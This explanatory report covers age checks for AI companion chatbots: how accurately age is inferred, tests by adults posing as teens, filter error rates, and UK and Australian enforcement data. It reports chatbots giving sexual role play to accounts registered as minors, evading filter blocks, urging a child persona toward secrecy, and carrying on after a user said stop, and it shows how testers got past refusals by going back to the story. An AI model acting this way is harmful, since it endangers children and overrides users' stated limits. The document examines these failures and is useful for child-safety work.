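The researchers tested the system on Chinese dialogues they generated with software. They produced 8,328, some from anonymised requests for emotional support and the rest from the topics of school textbooks and adult courses. They kept 1,665 for the final test, 833 with minors and 832 with adults. None of the test dialogues stated an age or school stage directly. Many of the adults, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams, were meant to be hard to tell from teenagers.

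The system recognised 90.4% of the minors (its recall), and 93.6% of the speakers it flagged as minors were minors (its precision). The same model family with a direct prompt, which also told it to consider whom each clue described, had a recall of 88.2% and a precision of 83.2%. The extra steps therefore found few additional minors but reduced the share of adults wrongly flagged from about 18% to about 6%. A safety classifier that the researchers had retrained for the task wrongly flagged few adults but missed nearly half of the minors.

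These figures leave out errors in the first step. On a separate set of 192 requests, the system started an age check in 86% of the cases where it should have. If misses in the two steps were independent, an operator using both would recognise about 78% of minors. Checking every conversation would avoid the misses in the first step, but it would mean profiling many more adults.

To see how hard the task is for people, the researchers gave 40 of the test dialogues, most of them chosen for difficulty, to 50 adults in their twenties. The readers were right 72.6% of the time on average, and 54.8% of the time on the dialogues closest to the boundary. Sending doubtful cases to one human moderator would therefore leave many errors. Pooling the readers' judgements helped, as the majority was right on 33 dialogues and wrong on five. The readers split evenly on the other two, and the speaker in each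 was a minor. The system scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% in three runs on the same 40 dialogues.

The dialogues came from emotional support and study help, and none included fictional role play. That matters for companions because the user and the chatbot may both stay in character for hours. The second step excludes quotations and other people's circumstances, but the test doesn't show whether it could distinguish a user from a character they play in the first person.

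### When most users are adults

Half of the speakers in the Chinese test were minors. The share is probably much smaller on a real service, so a larger proportion of the people the system flags as minors would be adults, even if it identified both groups as accurately as it did in the test.

Among 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are minors, the system's recall of 90.4% means it would flag 904 minors and miss 96. It would also flag 6.2% of the 9,000 adults, or about 557 people. Only 62% of the 1,461 flagged users would be minors. More than a third would be adults, compared with about one in 16 at the precision measured in the test. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of minors.

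| Minors among 10,000 users | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Precision, full system | Precision, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,522 | 310 | 94% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 1,809 | 495 | 79% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 904 | 557 | 62% | 35% |
| 500 | 452 | 588 | 43% | 21% |
| 100 | 90 | 613 | 13% | 5% |

The number of adults flagged in practice could be lower, because the test used adults who were unusually easy to mistake for teenagers, or higher, if the system checks every new conversation. If each check had an independent 6.2% chance of error, an adult who started 20 conversations would have about a 72% chance of at least one false flag. But real errors would cluster in certain people, such as an adult student who talks about coursework every night.

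The harm from a false flag depends on what the operator does next. Moving someone to a restricted mode until they pass a document check is a nuisance, and closing the account is much worse. If the second check is a face scan with a buffer threshold of 25, many wrongly flagged adults will fail it too, because the adults who write most like teenagers are often young.

The operator could wait for flags in several conversations before acting. This would spare some adults who are wrongly flagged, but a minor could have sexual conversations in the meantime. Age can take a long time to infer. Zaman and Garimella removed explicit statements about age and other personal characteristics from users' ChatGPT histories, then had a language model predict each user's age bracket from increasingly long parts of the history. Where the model reached the right bracket and stayed there, it typically needed 70%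 of the history, compared with only 5% for gender and country.

### Seventeen-year-olds and young adults

People's writing doesn't change abruptly when they turn 18. In *Aged to Perfection* (2025), a study of conversational English, the best classifier assigned about 73% of speakers to the right age group, but a map of the language features showed no clear boundaries between teenagers, young adults and older adults. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* gives age inference a low rating for assurance, partly because it often can't distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old by their behaviour.

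A small experiment shows that a 17-year-old's writing can badly mislead current models about the writer's age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six language models to match the answers to the three writers and, in separate sessions, to estimate each writer's age without a list of options.

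| Model | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult | Free estimate close to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0% |

Three of the models did worse than chance on the 17-year-old's answer, which random matching would assign to an adult two times in three. The free estimates are closer to what an operator needs, because an operator judging a real user's age doesn't have just two alternatives to rule out. Even the best model's estimate was close only a third of the time, and a guess of 20 counted as close although it would give the teenager access.

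Giving the models context changed their accuracy in ways an operator might not expect. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology exam cut its overall matching accuracy from 94% to 69%. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that people adapt their writing to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%, but the same reminder made no detectable difference for the three weakest models.

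For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or slightly higher when the model was wrong. An operator that sent only low-confidence cases to a moderator could therefore miss many of the errors.

Lee chose the three texts because their style contradicted the writers' ages, so the percentages don't estimate how often models misjudge teenagers. The models also judged single paragraphs, whereas a companion can draw on weeks of chat. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol was far more accurate overall than GPT-4o. But 17-year-olds who write formally are not rare, and on a companion service they may also try to seem older.

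Evidence from people who use companions is thinner still. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used GPT-4o-mini to pick out Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95.4% of the posts the model selected had the teen label, and it found 74.0% of all posts with that label. These were public posts, which people write differently from private chats, and the researchers didn't verify the writers' ages. If a 17-year-old's post read like an adult's, it might not have had the teen label, in which case overlooking it would not count as a miss.

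None of these experiments measured the error rate that matters most for companion services, because none used private companion chats from users of known age or compared a large group of 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- to 20-year-olds. The Chinese test put everyone under 18 in one category, so recall, which was 90.4% overall, could be much higher for 12-year-olds than for 17-year-olds.

### Dialect, disability and second languages

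A system that treats informal spelling as a sign of youth will misjudge some adults more often than others. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, showed people and language models pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. Swapping two letters in the word lowered GPT-5's estimate of the writer's age by 10.9 years on average and the human estimate by 7.6. Dropping the final g, as in "workin", lowered GPT-5's estimate by 10.5 years and the human estimate by 11.7.

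Dropped g's are common in several English dialects, and swapping letters is a common difficulty for people with dyslexia. Adults in both groups may therefore be wrongly rejected more often. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary chat, because the experiment marked the altered word and showed both spellings together. The experiment also didn't use writing by people with dyslexia, so the risk to them is inferred from the spelling results.

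The evidence on second-language writers is less direct. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), all six language models rated second-language writing lower than native writing, though they weren't told who had written it. The study didn't cover age. A model might mistake an adult's simple grammar for a child's, or a teenager's careful textbook English for an adult's, so the direction of any error is unclear.

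What people talk about can also bias age estimates. Zaman and Garimella found that, in the ChatGPT histories, the model put users with contemporary interests into younger brackets. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over correctly, including some who had asked about 3D modelling software. The study had no category for minors, so it doesn't show how many of those users an age check would have locked out.

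An operator could check its appeals for such bias by counting how many flagged adults in each group later prove their age with a document. That count would miss adults who gave up or had no document. It would also miss teenagers the software mistook for adults, because they would have no reason to appeal.

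## Tests of chatbots by adults posing as minors

An operator that knows a user is 15 still has to keep sexual content out of the replies. Much of the public evidence on how well operators do this comes from adults who open accounts posing as teenagers, talk to the chatbots and record the answers. Lawyers and legislators use the results. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to a US Senate committee, describes tests with accounts modelled on teenagers that covered sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders.

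### How long role play and user-made characters strain the controls

Developers train a model to turn down certain requests by giving it many examples and rewarding good answers. This works best when a request resembles the examples, such as a single message that plainly asks for sexual content. Role play may never include such a request. A story might start with two characters walking home, with each reply going only slightly further than the one before. Because the model generates text that fits the conversation so far, it usually follows a hundred romantic messages with another. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT performed well in short exchanges but kept to its limits less well in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios or tried out personas.

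An operator's written instructions can forbid sexual role play with minors, but on a service with user-made characters, the model is also supposed to follow descriptions written by strangers, such as one of a devoted older boyfriend. A long chat can also exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, pushing out the message in which the user gave their age, unless the service stores it separately. The instructions themselves can also allow sexual interactions with minors. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta exempted romantic role play from its ban on explicit content.

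Filters have trouble with stories because they often score each message alone or with only the few before it. A sentence about closing an office door is harmless alone but not in a story about a teacher and a 12-year-old pupil. A filter that processes the whole conversation costs more to run and has more text to misjudge. Even when a filter blocks a reply, the earlier story stays in the conversation, so the next reply can continue the scene in milder words.

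Limits on characters work only if the operator can tell which characters are unsuitable. Moderators can check a name and a description, but much of a character's behaviour appears only in conversation. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study of Character.AI by the US parents' group ParentsTogether Action and the child safety organisation Heat Initiative, put the number of characters on the service at 18 million. When the researchers published a character of their own, it went live immediately with no apparent safety review.

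A test of one character is also weak evidence about another. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots reply to people who describe distress or personal problems. They found no dominant pattern on Character.AI, probably because their sample mixed many user-made characters.

A teen mode turns on several of these controls together for accounts marked as under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, launched in August 2026, as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. It is not a separate model. A teen mode therefore has the weaknesses of the controls it combines, and the software must also keep adult settings from taking effect, however long the conversation lasts.

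### Who tested what

The table shows four of the main tests. One of them, Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), assesses the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company also offers animated companions, some of them designed for erotic role play.

| Test | Dates | Ages on the accounts | Amount of testing | What counted as harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, Meta's chatbots | January to April 2025 | Various, including 13 | Hundreds of conversations | Reporters' judgement of sexual content |
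| ParentsTogether Action, Character.AI | Published September 2025 | 13 to 15, for five personas aged 12 to 15 | About 50 hours with 50 characters | Any single reply with harmful content |
| Common Sense Media, Grok | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13 to 17, plus false adult ages | Text, voice, images, video and companions | Rating against a set of safety principles |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT | July to September 2026 | 13 to 17, plus some set to 19 | More than 4,000 prompts | Rating by severity and likelihood |

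Common Sense Media and a Stanford mental health laboratory had also assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika in spring 2025. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reported that testers easily got past the age gates and Character.AI's protections for teenagers.

### Sexual replies on accounts with a teenager's age

Many of the failures happened on accounts that carried a teenager's age, so a better age check would not have prevented them.

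Wall Street Journal reporters using Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds got Meta's official assistant, Meta AI, to engage in sexual role play, even when they began by stating their supposed age and school year. The assistant often refused or changed the scene to something innocent, such as building a snowman, but the reporters could regularly get past this by returning to the story.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its companions. A spokesman said the scenario was so manufactured that it was hypothetical, and referred to people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products". But a Meta employee wrote in an internal note that the chatbot would produce inappropriate content within a few prompts, even after the user said they were 13.

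Researchers from ParentsTogether Action indicated a minor's age to Character.AI twice, once in the account and again within the first five minutes of each conversation. They recorded 669 harmful replies, of which 296, or about one every ten minutes, fell under grooming and sexual exploitation. This category ranged from flirting and excessive praise to simulated sexual acts, so not all 296 replies were sexually explicit. All the grooming conversations involved characters presented as adults.

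Character.AI's filters intervened in some of these conversations. In one, a filter blocked a teacher character's attempt to begin a sexual scene with a persona aged 12, but the romance between them continued. In another, after a block, the chatbot told the same persona to move to a "private chat" and explained how, although the chat was already private. Stopping the conversation or changing its subject would have been more effective than removing a single message.

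The chatbots were also inconsistent about ages. In separate conversations, characters treated a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old as about 17, and another character, established as an adult, gave replies that contradicted its age. In December 2024, Character.AI had announced new limits on teenagers' messages and on the replies to them, so the service already had protections for teenagers when the study tested it.

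If a user gave an age under 18 in the Grok app, xAI limited the account to ordinary chat, two children's voice modes and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content. Grok's image generator also produced sexualised pictures when Kids Mode was on.

Teenagers could also reach sexual content on Grok without Good Rudi failing. Grok's website didn't ask for an age, and the app accepted a false birth date. Grok sometimes asked whether the user was 18, but accepted the answer without checking it. xAI warned in its terms that the service might produce suggestive dialogue and sexual situations, depending on how people used it, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum age of 13.

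### What the companies fixed

After the reporters shared their findings, Meta gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of its assistant that would not go beyond kissing. The company also sharply limited explicit talk in celebrity voices. Nusca (2025), in *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual*, also reported that Meta changed its chatbots after the investigation. Meta had already decided in late 2024 to bar registered teenagers from chatbots made by other users.

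Even after Meta's fix, The Wall Street Journal found in the days before publication that Meta AI still often allowed sexual role play when a user said they were underage. This probably happened on accounts registered to adults, since teenage accounts now had the restricted version. The fix seems to have relied on the account's registered age rather than what the user wrote, so it did little to protect a 14-year-old who had registered with a false birth date.

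In October 2025, Meta announced that teenagers' AI chats would follow the standard for PG-13 films, a US rating that warns parents some material may not suit children under 13. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocates were sceptical. A film board rates a finished film, whereas Meta has to turn the standard into rules for replies its chatbots haven't yet written, so the label alone gives little indication of what a teenager will receive.

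Character.AI instead closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. This removed the feature in which the researchers had found the harm, but only for users the company knew were minors. It did not show whether better filters could have made the feature safe.

xAI's best-known change concerned images. In January 2026 it restricted the editing of pictures of real people, after users had produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. xAI and X, the social network that includes Grok, blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking". Common Sense Media's testers could still obtain revealing images fairly easily after the restriction. The change also did nothing about sexual conversations with companions.

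The most encouraging result came from testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, who found that ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual role play. OpenAI's written rules also prohibit non-explicit first-person sexual role play with under-18s. This rule leaves the model less to judge than Meta's limit at kissing, because there is no permitted romantic stage from which a story can gradually escalate. But it rules out the romantic role play that draws some people to companions, so an operator such as Replika would lose more by adopting it than OpenAI does.

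The testers used text on American accounts. They did not test voice, image generation, group chats or the settings that change ChatGPT's style, any of which could produce different results. OpenAI says its safeguards cannot guarantee an appropriate response every time, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

The teen protections also have to switch on. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and later stated outright that they were 13. One reply referred to what people are like "at 13", but OpenAI's software never moved the accounts to the teen mode. The protections that the testers had found effective were therefore off, though this doesn't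 mean the accounts received sexual role play.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before its parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This objection applies to the alerts that parents should have received about self-harm. It doesn't explain why the adult-registered accounts stayed in adult mode, because the age software didn't require a parent to link anything. OpenAI helps to fund Common Sense Media, which is a reason to check the findings for leniency, but the group gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

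That rating covers more than sexual content, so a parent or regulator who wants to know about sexual role play has to look at the individual findings. ChatGPT and Grok both received "Unacceptable Risk", but ChatGPT's serious failures concerned mental health crises and alerts to parents, while Grok produced explicit sexual content on accounts registered to minors.

### How much a simulated minor can show

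One sexual reply to an account registered as a 13-year-old's disproves a claim that the controls always work. These tests don't show how many actual 13-year-olds receive such replies, because the testers chose the services, characters and messages.

The Character.AI study shows how the choice of characters affects a count. The researchers picked 50 characters that had at least 5,000 previous interactions and would appeal to their personas, which is reasonable because children choose characters that way too. After 15 minutes with each, they dropped 24 whose replies showed too little initiative or curiosity, so about three quarters of the testing time went to the 26 most forthcoming characters. The rate of one sexual reply every ten minutes therefore doesn't describe the service as a whole, though a child might also give up on a dull character.

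The researchers counted replies rather than conversations, so one conversation that turned romantic early could add dozens to the total, while an hour-long innocent one added nothing. The share of conversations with any sexual content would be easier to compare across services.

Testers also influence how these conversations develop. In the published excerpts, some personas declared their love for an adult character or agreed to go further, and the researchers deliberately raised sensitive topics in some conversations. A child who changed the subject might have had a different experience. But curious teenagers do flirt with chatbots, and an operator has to plan for those who agree to go further.

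The tests may understate how often the safeguards fail. The Grok testers avoided sophisticated ways of breaking them because most teenagers wouldn't know these methods, but some do and can share them with friends. A teenager may also talk to one character for months. Chu and colleagues followed 110 people who talked weekly to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and found that its replies changed over four weeks. When people were distressed, it asked fewer follow-up questions, but when the distress was internal, it also set more boundaries or referred them to outside help. The study didn't cover minors or sexual content, but it suggests that a one-hour test can't predict a chatbot's replies a month later, and that they won't necessarily get worse.

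A test that finds no failures also needs careful interpretation. If testers tried to start sexual role play 100 times and the chatbot refused every time, its true failure rate could still be 3%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass about one in 20 such tests if the attempts were independent. A large service might receive hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a 3% failure rate would then mean thousands of failures.

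To measure frequency, a test would select characters at random in proportion to their use, run the same script several times with each, and report how many conversations turned sexual. The ChatGPT assessment came closer to this than the others in one respect, because the testers ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account before and after the teen mode launched. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the teen mode from that of a new model.

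Only the operators have records of what their chatbots send to real teenagers. They could have auditors draw a random sample of conversations from accounts with a known age, with names removed, and count the sexual replies. Automated grading would make a large sample affordable, but graders make errors. When Chu and colleagues had a Gemini model label chatbot replies, it found only about a third of the replies that human readers judged to be pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user to other help, so an audit with that grader would count far too few refusals.

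### What users say about stated ages and refusals

Unlike these tests, users' posts don't depend on an adult tester's choices. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the September 2026 study of Reddit posts, includes the account mentioned earlier of a chatbot that continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. Other users described similar failures when they tried to set limits. One had set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another told the chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Some users edited the chatbot's messages to remove unwanted advances.

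These accounts are relevant to Meta's objection that sexual replies appear only when someone works hard to produce them, because a person who asks for a parent figure hasn't asked for sex. But the accounts concern Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI, so they don't test the claim for Meta's own chatbots.

Of the 3,930 posts in the study, 801 touched on chatbots that fell into romantic, sexual or stereotyped gender roles. That fifth of posts is not an estimate of how many teenage users receive unwanted sexual replies. The 801 include posts about characters with the wrong gender or pronouns, and the researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. People are also more likely to write about a disturbing conversation than an ordinary one, and nobody confirmed the writers' ages.

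### Filters that miss sexual content or block innocent messages

Adults who test chatbots by posing as minors mostly look for sexual content that gets through. They pay less attention to harmless messages that a filter blocks, although an operator has to keep both errors low. A benchmark can measure both by running a filter on a fixed set of conversations that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

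In 2025, Yu and colleagues published YouthSafe, a moderation filter trained for young users, with a benchmark of 12,449 labelled excerpts covering 78 types of risk to young people, including grooming and violations of personal boundaries. YouthSafe did better on it than widely used filters, which did poorly and often missed harm that depended on context. The excerpts are much shorter than the weeks of role play on a companion service, so a filter that scores well can recognise grooming in a passage but may not notice a slow change over a thousand messages.

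If sexual replies are rare, a filter can block more harmless replies than sexual ones, just as age inference can flag more adults than minors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 10,000 replies to teenagers are sexual, and that a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 2% of the other 9,900. It would let five sexual replies through and block 198 harmless ones, about two thirds of everything it blocked. The harmless replies could include a story with a first kiss.

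When a filter blocks acceptable content, the operator comes under pressure to weaken it. The Wall Street Journal reported that at a hacking contest in 2023, Meta's chatbot was far less likely than its rivals to produce improper content, but was also more boring. Sources familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Mark Zuckerberg then complained of too much caution, and that the company loosened its limits. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

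Teenagers can also lose support when apps ban minors. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites a user who wrote that an app had helped with their mental health until it banned minors. Another post asked for sensible limits and a ban on sexual material for younger users instead of a total ban.

Wrongly blocking a message can even interfere with protecting children. In the ParentsTogether Action study, a therapist character asked a 13-year-old persona how old she was. The service blocked the reply "13", although the account listed that age and the tester had already given it in the same chat. A filter meant to stop children from sharing personal details may have caused the block. The character later praised the persona's plan to lie to her parents and visit a man she had met online.

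## Measured effects of age checks on pornography and social media sites

Pornography and social media sites have used age checks on a far larger scale than companion services, and the United Kingdom has the most detailed public record of the results. Its Online Safety Act requires sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective age assurance", a legal standard for checks that correctly tell children from adults. The duties took full effect in July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, reviews roughly the first six months in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026).

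### 69 million checks on 32 services

Ofcom used its legal powers to demand data from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services, which are not a representative sample. Together, the services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The total counts checks, not people, so someone who proved their age on three sites is counted three times. It excludes age inference, which runs in the background.

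On the pornography sites, 68% of completed checks used facial age estimation. Another 12% used a mobile network's records, and 12% used the user's email address, which a supplier looks up in the records of organisations such as banks and utility companies. Digital identity services accounted for only 2%, although 12 of the 19 sites offered them. One provider dropped them after a week because the process was long and people abandoned it.

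Across the services that ran age checks, an average of 57.8% of the people who completed a check passed. The rate varied widely between methods and types of service. It is a poor measure of accuracy because nobody knows the true ages of the people who failed. If 420 of 1,000 people fail a face scan that requires an estimated age of at least 25, they could be mostly 16-year-olds or mostly 22-year-olds, who are adults. Ofcom also could not tell how many people who failed one check went on to pass a second.

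Services that bought age checks from a supplier paid a median of about 6p per check, and no service's average exceeded 30p.

### Safeguards that services left out

Many of the faults Ofcom found were in how services had set up their checks. Just under two thirds of services using facial age estimation had a buffer threshold, an estimated age above 18 that users must reach to pass. Four of the five social media services that put adult content behind a face scan had no such buffer. The most common threshold was 21, in a range from 20 to 25. A service using 21 should expect to let in more 17-year-olds than the roughly 2% accepted by the best algorithms in NIST's tests at a threshold of 25.

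Liveness detection was more common. Of 29 services using facial age estimation, 25 said they had it and two more asked for a video selfie, which has a similar purpose. The other two were still considering liveness detection.

Services also knew little about how well their checks worked. Many relied on their suppliers' tests and had no evidence of how the product performed on their own users. Ofcom told them to keep monitoring their suppliers and to watch for changes to settings that could weaken a check. Only six of the 32 services could say how many appeals had succeeded. Most never repeated a check, so an account verified by an adult stayed verified even if someone else used it later.

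### Older teenagers on dating apps

Dating apps resemble adults-only companions more closely than pornography sites do, because users have accounts and return to continue conversations. All four dating services in the review barred under-18s and used facial age estimation, but several had no buffer threshold and two had no liveness detection.

In December 2025, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the law required age checks. Some may have opened an app and seen only the age check, but visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, far longer than a check takes. The December figure is based on only 118 teenagers, so a modest fall could have gone undetected.

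The services later identified fewer than four in every 10,000 checked users as under 18. Given the audience data, the rate is probably this low because the apps rarely found the minors who had got in, not because the age checks worked very well. The services have begun adding buffer thresholds and liveness detection after Ofcom raised the matter with them.

An operator of an adults-only companion could make the same mistake if it judged its age check by the number of minors its moderators remove.

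### The regulator's case against age inference

Four of the nine social media services relied mainly on age inference to check users' stated ages. If the result is inconclusive, or the user tries to open adult content, the service may ask for a face scan or a document.

Age-inference software has nothing to analyse until a child has joined and used the service, and the child can see harmful material in the meantime. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) therefore rules out using inference to enforce a minimum age, as Ofcom had already done for pornography sites. Ofcom expects platforms that admit children to restrict everyone they have not yet found to be an adult, even users who say they are over 18.

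The other objection is that the software seems to miss many children. Ofcom asked the four services how many users they treated as children and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates included people who browse without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Two services said they kept sensitive content from anyone who was not logged in.

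Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. It did not name the services or publish the proportions. The finding is a good reason to distrust a platform's assurances, but without a miss rate it can't be compared with the 90% recall of the Chinese system tested on artificial dialogues.

Surveys provide little evidence that platforms have reduced children's exposure to harmful content. In spring 2025, 70% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks. In November and December, after the duties took effect, 73% did. Poor age checks are only one possible cause of this exposure, since content filters can also fail. However, the share who had seen something that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%.

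The platforms argue that age inference is less intrusive than collecting identity documents from millions of young people. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts it as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, but not as a substitute for one. That seems sensible, because inference can catch a child who used an adult's face or licence to pass the check at sign-up.

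In July, Ofcom announced a formal investigation into TikTok's age checks (*Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*, 2026). It told other platforms to switch to methods it lists as capable of being highly effective, or to prove that their age inference systems work.

### What the tracking software recorded

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used tracking software to log the sites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 opened on their phones, tablets and computers. Researchers installed the software with the consent of parents and children, and it tracked each child for 28 days at some point between October 2025 and March 2026. Tracking avoids relying on children's own reports, which is useful because they may not want to tell a researcher that they have looked for pornography.

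In that time, 54 of the children (8%) opened a pornography site for at least a second. The regulator describes them as attempting to access pornography. This is probably right for most, since 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once, but some visits may have been pop-up ads.

The 54 children visited 257 pornography sites. Of these, 118 had age checks, 18 blocked British visitors, and 121 (47%) had no age check or block. Half of the children visited only sites with checks, while the other half reached at least one site without a check or block and so most likely saw pornography.

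Of all the visits, 87% lasted under 30 seconds and 65% under 10. Ofcom interprets this as children moving quickly from site to site, perhaps looking for one without a check. The averages below, calculated from the study's totals, show that visits to sites without checks were mostly no longer than visits to sites with them, so the short visits don't show that the checks were working.

| What a visitor sees before the age check | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
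|---|---|---|---|
| A blank page | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| Blurred pictures | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| Clear pictures, without nudity | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| The start of a video | 111 | 55 min | 30 seconds |
| No age check | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |

Children's visits to sites without age checks lasted about as long as their visits to sites that should have shown them only a blank page and an age check. Visit length is therefore weak evidence that the checks deterred anyone. It is more useful for deciding where to put the checks, because children stayed longest on sites that let them browse pictures before the check.

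The table also leaves out one child whose use would have heavily skewed the averages. This child visited pornographic comic and animation sites, none of which had an age check, on 23 of the 28 days, and accounted for more than half of all the time the children spent on pornography. A low average across the group therefore doesn't rule out heavy use by an individual child.

The most direct evidence of deterrence comes from only five children, who took part in both rounds and visited pornography sites each time. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after it introduced checks, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. One boy, aged 14, had used only Pornhub in the first round, for 26 minutes. The check probably kept him off Pornhub, but in the second round he tried 25 sites and spent an hour on them, including 25 minutes on one that had no check.

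The study can't show how much children's use changed overall, because Ofcom changed its methods between rounds and does not compare the results. It doesn't cover games consoles or some tablets, and on Apple devices the tracker stopped working when a child turned on a personal VPN. It also excludes anyone over 14, though older teenagers are more likely to look for sexual content and can more easily pass for adults.

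The study uses Pornhub as its example of an effective check. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, was meeting its duty to keep children from pornography. The investigation is a reason not to treat the fall in five children's visits as settled proof that the check works, though it is not a finding against the company.

### Fewer visitors, or the same visitors elsewhere

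Website traffic data cover many more people than a panel of 701 children, but do not separate minors from adults. Ofcom used estimates from Similarweb, an analytics company, to track traffic to 58 pornography sites from April 2025 to January 2026. Daily visitors fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks in July and stayed broadly stable at those that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

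Daily visitors across some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third. The total would not have fallen if everyone who met an age check had moved to a site without one, so displacement can't be the whole explanation. Some people watched less pornography; 47% of adults surveyed by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, said they had cut down. Others may have proved their age on one site and stopped visiting the rest.

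Some of the missing visitors may still be using the sites without being counted. A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user in the UK appear to be in another country, where the site may not ask for proof of age. Similarweb's site figures miss people who were already connected to a VPN when they started browsing. Estimated daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the duties took effect to 2.2 million in 2026. These data don't show how many of the extra million are children, or how many use a VPN for pornography.

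The popularity rankings are a clearer sign that visitors moved to sites without age checks. In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks and another ten blocked British visitors, which left 26 open to anyone. The number with checks was up from 41 the previous August, but it had been falling since January as sites without checks became more popular.

Small sites are the main gap in age-check coverage. About 90% of the busier sites had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited ones. The checks may cost only pennies, but a site funded by advertising also loses the income from every adult who leaves. Small sites are also easy to find. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornography terms, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

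Enforcement reduces the number of sites people can enter without an age check. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of them had added checks or blocked British visitors. But Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services, so it can investigate only a small share of them individually.

### Age limits of 16 in Australia and the UK

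On 10 December 2025, Australia began barring under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. In January 2026, eSafety said the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, which means many of them must have had several accounts, and the total may include some adults' accounts.

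The figure shows that platforms could find a large number of underage accounts once the law required it. It does not measure the share of under-16s who lost access, because it leaves out accounts the platforms missed and any that children later opened with a false birth date. A companion operator's count of closed accounts has the same limitation.

The UK plans a similar ban from March 2027. In preparation, the regulator Ofcom published *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) at the end of October. According to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Ofcom accepts four methods: matching a photo document to a live image, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimation. It suggests backing up facial age estimates with a second method.

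Credit card, mobile network and email checks are not on the list because they can prove only that someone is 18 or older. An adults-only companion could still use them, but they cannot separate 16-year-olds from younger children. An operator that set a lower age limit would therefore lose some of the checks that adults find easiest. Email and mobile network checks together made up nearly a quarter of all checks on the pornography services in the July review.

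### What carries over to companion AI

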